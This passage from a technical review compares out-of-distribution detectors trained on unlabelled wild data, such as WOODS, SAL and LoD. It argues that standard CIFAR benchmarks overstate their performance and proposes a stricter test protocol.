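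A real team has no validation set of known outliers. It could choose the detector that accepts the fewest wild inputs at a fixed false alarm rate, as Katz-Samuels and colleagues suggest, but this is a much weaker signal. If 10% of wild inputs are outliers (π = 0.1) and two detectors' miss rates differ by 2 percentage points, the shares of wild inputs they accept differ by only 0.2 points. Sampling error on 10,000 wild inputs is about 0.3 points, although running both detectors on the same inputs cancels some of it. Results tuned on known outliers are therefore closer to a method's best performance than to what a team should expect.

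### The standard tests

In the usual benchmark, the wild data combine a random half of the CIFAR training images with pictures from one outside source. Researchers train a separate detector for each source and test it on other pictures from that source. The table gives FPR95 with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and π = 0.1. ASH, which simplifies a trained network's internal activations before scoring an input, is the best method in Du and colleagues' comparison among those that use no wild data.

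| Method | House numbers | Places365 | LSUN, cropped | LSUN, resized | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASH, no wild data | 21.36% | 68.37% | 15.27% | 68.18% | 40.87% | 42.81% |
| Outlier exposure | 1.57% | 60.24% | 3.83% | 0.93% | 27.89% | 18.89% |
| Energy regularisation | 1.47% | 54.67% | 2.52% | 2.68% | 37.26% | 19.72% |
| WOODS | 0.52% | 37.90% | 0.93% | 0.38% | 17.92% | 11.53% |
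| WOODS-alt | 0.12% | 29.58% | 0.11% | 0.07% | 9.12% | 7.80% |
| SAL | 0.07% | 3.53% | 0.06% | 0.02% | 5.73% | 1.88% |
| LoD | 0% | 3.34% | 0% | 0% | 4.79% | 1.63% |

WOODS-alt is the variant of WOODS that replaces the energy with the output of a small extra network. The 7.80% that Du et al. and Geng et al. both list for WOODS is the result for WOODS-alt. WOODS itself averages 11.53%.

The gains from wild data are real, but the benchmark makes them easy to achieve. A detector trained on wild data full of house numbers can succeed by recognising house numbers, without learning what an unfamiliar picture looks like. Pictures from another dataset may also differ from CIFAR in sharpness, framing or compression, so a detector could pick them out without recognising what they show. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that using different datasets makes the task easier.

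Three of the five outlier sources no longer separate the best methods. SAL and LoD miss less than 0.1% of the outliers from each, so their average miss rates differ only because of Places365 and Textures. The averages are 0.25 percentage points apart. Du and colleagues report a spread of ±0.11 for SAL over ten runs, but Geng and colleagues give no spread for LoD.

The random split hides another weakness. WOODS, SAL and LoD all assume that the labelled images and the ID images in the wild data follow the same distribution, and the random split ensures that they do. The benchmark therefore has no equivalent of the night-time elephants, so it can't show how many such images a method would reject.

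The benchmark is still in use. *Medix* reports an average FPR95 of 5.42% on CIFAR-100 at π = 0.5, ahead of WOODS at 6.74%. Its main tables leave out SAL and LoD. For the same sources and outlier share, Geng and colleagues list SAL at 1.40% and LoD at 1.05%. Most of the difference between Medix and SAL comes from Places365, where Medix misses 15.99% of the outliers and SAL misses 1.27%.

### New kinds of outliers

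The results are very different when the outliers change after training. In their non-stationary tests, Katz-Samuels and colleagues put random web pictures in the wild data and tested on the five usual sources. The table gives the FPR95 on CIFAR-100 for WOODS at π = 0.1 and for the plain energy score of a classifier trained only on ID data.

| Test outliers | Energy, no wild data | WOODS, same source in wild data | WOODS, random pictures in wild data |
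|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 85.82% | 0.52% | 71.67% |
| Places365 | 80.56% | 37.90% | 64.19% |
| LSUN, cropped | 35.32% | 0.93% | 15.03% |
| LSUN, resized | 79.47% | 0.38% | 59.27% |
| Textures | 79.41% | 17.92% | 61.38% |
| Average | 72.12% | 11.53% | 54.31% |

The last column is more relevant for a team that moves its camera to another reserve. WOODS still improves on the plain energy score, but only by 18 percentage points on average instead of 61. Some methods that use no wild data do better than WOODS on house numbers. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the ID classes, misses 57.52% of them, and ASH misses 21.36%. However, these methods had the advantage of all 50,000 labelled images, twice as many as WOODS.

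The rise from 0.52% to 71.67% reflects more than the change of source, because random pictures are also harder outliers to learn from. WOODS misses 55.51% of new random pictures even after training on others from the same collection. Training length also differed, with 50 epochs in this setting and 100 in the stationary one.

Contamination explains little of the rise. When Katz-Samuels and colleagues set π to 1, so that the wild data contained only outliers, WOODS still missed 62.13% of the house-number images, so even a perfect filter might not have helped much here.

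The choice of ID data also matters. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the same change of outliers raises WOODS's FPR95 on house numbers only from 0.15% to 5.70%, so non-stationary tests run on CIFAR-10 alone would make the problem look minor.

WOODS-alt beats WOODS in the stationary tests, but Katz-Samuels and colleagues report that it did worse on new outliers in some experiments, though they give no figures. A team that chose between the two by average score on the standard tests could therefore pick the wrong one.

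SAL and LoD also get worse when the outliers change. Du and colleagues repeated the random-picture test on SAL, but only with CIFAR-10. SAL's FPR95 averaged 7.5% over the five sources, about ten times the 0.71% of the stationary setting. Geng and colleagues ran a similar test with a smaller set of 25,000 random pictures, and the average FPR95 was 9.76% for WOODS, 8.08% for SAL and 5.67% for LoD. LoD's lead over SAL came mainly from Places365 and Textures. On the other three sources, the two were within 1.5 percentage points.

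The older methods did surprisingly badly in that comparison. Outlier exposure had an average FPR95 of 56.53%, compared with 17.9% in the results of Katz-Samuels and colleagues for the same ID data and outlier share. Its classification accuracy was also lower, at 83.04% instead of 94.21%. The smaller set of pictures probably does not explain these differences, because WOODS scored almost the same in both papers. A training problem in the rerun seems more likely, which is a reason for caution about other comparisons in which Geng and colleagues reran the older methods.

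A smaller change can also cause many misses. Du and colleagues tested SAL with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and two versions of Tiny ImageNet, one with cropped pictures and one with shrunken pictures. They put one version in the wild data and tested on the other.

| Method | FPR95, shrunk pictures | FPR95, cropped pictures |
|---|---|---|
| SAL | 43.11% | 19.30% |
| LoD | 23.54% | 9.67% |

The LoD figures come from Geng and colleagues, who used the same design. LoD does roughly twice as well as SAL but still misses almost a quarter of the shrunk pictures. Without results for the same version in both roles, it is unclear how much of this comes from the change of version and how much from Tiny ImageNet being difficult in either form.

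### Rare outliers

Lowering π makes outliers rarer and gives the ID images more influence over training. Katz-Samuels and colleagues varied it from 0.05 to 1, again with random pictures as the outliers in the wild data and CIFAR-100 as the ID data. The first three columns of results are for new random pictures, so the test outliers there come from the same source as those in training.

| π | Outlier exposure, random pictures | Energy regularisation, random pictures | WOODS, random pictures | WOODS, house numbers |
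|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 75.33% | 66.91% | 62.48% | 74.54% |
| 0.1 | 72.18% | 64.24% | 55.51% | 71.67% |
| 0.2 | 65.40% | 56.07% | 49.87% | 71.61% |
| 0.5 | 53.70% | 48.12% | 45.00% | 69.41% |
| 1 | 44.29% | 43.42% | 45.61% | 62.13% |

The share of outliers in the wild data, π, affects which method looks best. When the wild data contain only outliers, the three methods differ by no more than about two percentage points on random pictures, which is within measurement error. At π = 0.05, WOODS is 13 points ahead of outlier exposure. A test at a high outlier share would not show the main advantage of a method designed for mixed data.

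The standard tests are less sensitive. When Du and colleagues lowered π from 0.1 to 0.05, the average FPR95 over the five usual sources rose from 1.88% to 2.8% for SAL and from 18.89% to 21.6% for outlier exposure. House numbers, one of those sources, are so easy to recognise that a detector needs only a few examples.

Even the stricter results may be optimistic, because the outliers came from a much larger pool than a real collection would provide. For each training step, Katz-Samuels and colleagues drew 128 wild images, each with probability π of being an outlier. They drew the outliers from about 200,000 random pictures, whatever the value of π. If an epoch is one pass through the 25,000 labelled images, training at π = 0.05 would draw about 62,500 outliers in 50 epochs, most of them different pictures. A real collection with 25,000 ID photographs and the same outlier share would contain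 only about 1,300 outliers, so training would repeat each one many times.

*Medix* raises the related objection that WOODS and SAL assume a fixed ratio of ID images to outliers in every batch, while real wild data come as one random mixture. The lowest π in any of these experiments is 0.05. At π = 0.01, the filters of SAL and LoD would have to find about 250 outliers among 25,000 ID photographs.

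### Similar classes

Outliers are harder to detect when they come from the same dataset as the ID data and differ only in class. Du and colleagues used the first 50 classes of CIFAR-100 as ID data and the last 50 as outliers. In another test, they used CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers.

| Test | FPR95, WOODS | FPR95, SAL | AUROC, WOODS | AUROC, SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of CIFAR-100 against the other half | 41.28% | 29.71% | 89.74% | 93.13% |
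| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 38.92% | 24.51% | 93.27% | 95.55% |

If a batch of wild photographs held 1,000 outliers, SAL would accept 19 of them at its standard-test rate of 1.88%, and 297 at 29.71%. Yet its AUROC falls only from 99.51% to 93.13%, which still looks respectable. These tests are also stationary, so the detector has trained on the same kinds of outliers that it later misses.

Geng and colleagues went further and built four "hard benchmarks":

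- **CIFAR10:** six CIFAR-10 classes are ID and the other four are outliers.
- **CIFAR+10:** four CIFAR-10 classes are ID, and ten CIFAR-100 classes that don't overlap with them are outliers.
- **CIFAR+50:** this has the same design with 50 CIFAR-100 classes as outliers.
- **TinyImageNet:** 20 classes are ID and the remaining 180 are outliers.

Geng and colleagues chose the classes at random, repeated each test with five different splits and averaged the results. They put 70% of the images from the outlier classes in the wild data. No earlier results existed for the other methods, so they ran those methods with the published code. The table gives the average FPR95 over the four benchmarks, next to the averages from the standard tests. The WOODS figure for the standard tests is the one Geng and colleagues list, which is for WOODS-alt.

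| Method | Standard tests, π = 0.1 | Hard, π = 0.1 | Hard, π = 0.5 | Hard, π = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 18.89% | 36.69% | 25.95% | 20.09% |
| Energy regularisation | 19.72% | 44.86% | 24.70% | 16.32% |
| WOODS | 7.80% | 37.86% | 28.42% | 25.58% |
| SAL | 1.88% | 19.18% | 19.16% | 19.39% |
| LoD | 1.63% | 13.41% | 12.94% | 12.59% |

The hard splits change the methods' ranking as well as their scores. WOODS does about as badly as outlier exposure at π = 0.1, although it is far ahead on the standard tests. At π = 0.9, where the wild data are nearly all outliers, energy regularisation beats both WOODS and SAL.

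The averages also conceal large differences between the four benchmarks. These are the FPR95s at π = 0.1:

| Method | CIFAR10 | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 30.83% | 11.40% | 22.21% | 82.30% |
| Energy regularisation | 38.36% | 16.40% | 36.18% | 88.48% |
| WOODS | 32.33% | 22.39% | 22.12% | 74.60% |
| SAL | 12.95% | 4.76% | 10.66% | 48.35% |
| LoD | 2.56% | 1.50% | 1.96% | 47.61% |

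On the three CIFAR benchmarks, LoD misses a third to a fifth as many outliers as SAL. On TinyImageNet it misses 47.61%, almost as many as SAL, which misses 48.35%. LoD's AUROC there is higher (91.55% against 86.71%), so it ranks the images better overall, but hardly better near the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. TinyImageNet is the benchmark most like the camera trap, which can recognise five animals and may photograph hundreds of others.

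The team that proposed LoD produced all of its results and also designed the hard benchmarks. The odd result for outlier exposure with random pictures suggests that at least some of the reruns may understate the older methods' performance. Energy regularisation also has a classification accuracy of only 86.98% on the hard benchmarks at π = 0.1, compared with about 91% to 92% for the other methods. Du and colleagues independently found SAL well ahead of WOODS on similar classes, but they proposed SAL, so a comparison by a team with no method of its own would be stronger evidence.

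### Does SAL's flat record point to model bias?

SAL's average on the hard benchmarks stays between 19.16% and 19.39% as π rises from 0.1 to 0.9, while outlier exposure's falls by 17 percentage points. SAL's FPR95 on Textures is also nearly constant across all the outlier shares that Du and colleagues tested.

Model bias would explain this. If SAL's ID classifier mistakes cheetahs for leopards, the filter misses most cheetahs whether the wild data contain 100 or 10,000 of them. Adding outliers then gives the detector more giraffes to learn from, but few of the cheetahs it needs.

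LoD's results on the CIFAR benchmarks fit this account. With four CIFAR-10 classes as outliers, LoD misses 2.56% of the outlier images and SAL misses 12.95%. The classes can therefore be separated, and the difference probably comes from the filter, since the two methods' second stages are almost the same. On TinyImageNet the two methods do about equally badly, so something else may be limiting both, such as the features that the second stage takes from the ID classifier or a real overlap between the classes.

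But results that barely change with π aren't by themselves evidence of bias. LoD's average falls only from 13.41% to 12.59%, even though its filter is supposed to be free of this bias. A method's results could also barely change because it already has enough outliers at π = 0.1.

The way the researchers mixed the data could also explain why SAL's results are flat across π. In the CIFAR10 benchmark, 15,000 ID images go into the wild data, and the four outlier classes can supply about 14,000 outliers. Reaching π = 0.9 with all those ID images would take 135,000 outliers, so Geng and colleagues must have reused outliers or left out most of the ID images. If they reused outliers, the detector may have had much the same set of distinct outliers at every π, and SAL's results would be flat whether or not its classifier was biased.

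Counting the images that SAL's filter misses in each class would help show whether bias is the cause. If it is, the filter should miss the same classes at every π, and the ID classifier should be confident about the missed images. The filter's overall miss rate, which Du and colleagues measured on Textures, can't show whether this happens.

### A test protocol

The following protocol would expose both weaknesses with datasets that researchers already use:

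1. **Split one dataset by class.** Make some classes ID, put a second group in the wild data as outliers, and keep a third group for testing only. Test the same detector on new images from the second and third groups, and repeat with several random splits. The difference between the two groups shows how much the detector depends on having met its outliers before.
2. **Mix the wild data once.** Build a fixed collection in which each image appears a single time, with outlier shares of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. To separate the effect of contamination from that of having fewer outliers, run another version with the same number of outliers at every share. Also include a collection with no outliers, to see how many ID images the filter marks.
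3. **Make some wild ID images look different.** Darken or blur a known fraction of them, leave the labelled ones unchanged, and count how many of the altered images the detector rejects.
4. **Tune without labelled outliers.** Choose all settings from labelled ID images and held-out wild images, and apply the same rule to every method.
5. **Fix the decision threshold before opening the test set.** Use the built-in cut at zero, and separately a cut that rejects 5% of held-out ID images. Keep each threshold the same for all outliers.
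6. **Report both error rates at each fixed threshold.** Give AUROC and FPR95 next to them. A high miss rate with a good AUROC suggests a badly placed threshold, while a poor AUROC means that moving the threshold can't solve the problem.
7. **Report the filter's errors.** For methods that filter first, give the share of outliers missed in each class, the share of ID images wrongly marked and the purity of the candidates.
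8. **Include a detector that uses no wild data.** Train it on the same labelled images, and report the classification accuracy and the spread over splits for every method. If this detector does better on the third group of classes, the wild data have made detection of new outliers worse.
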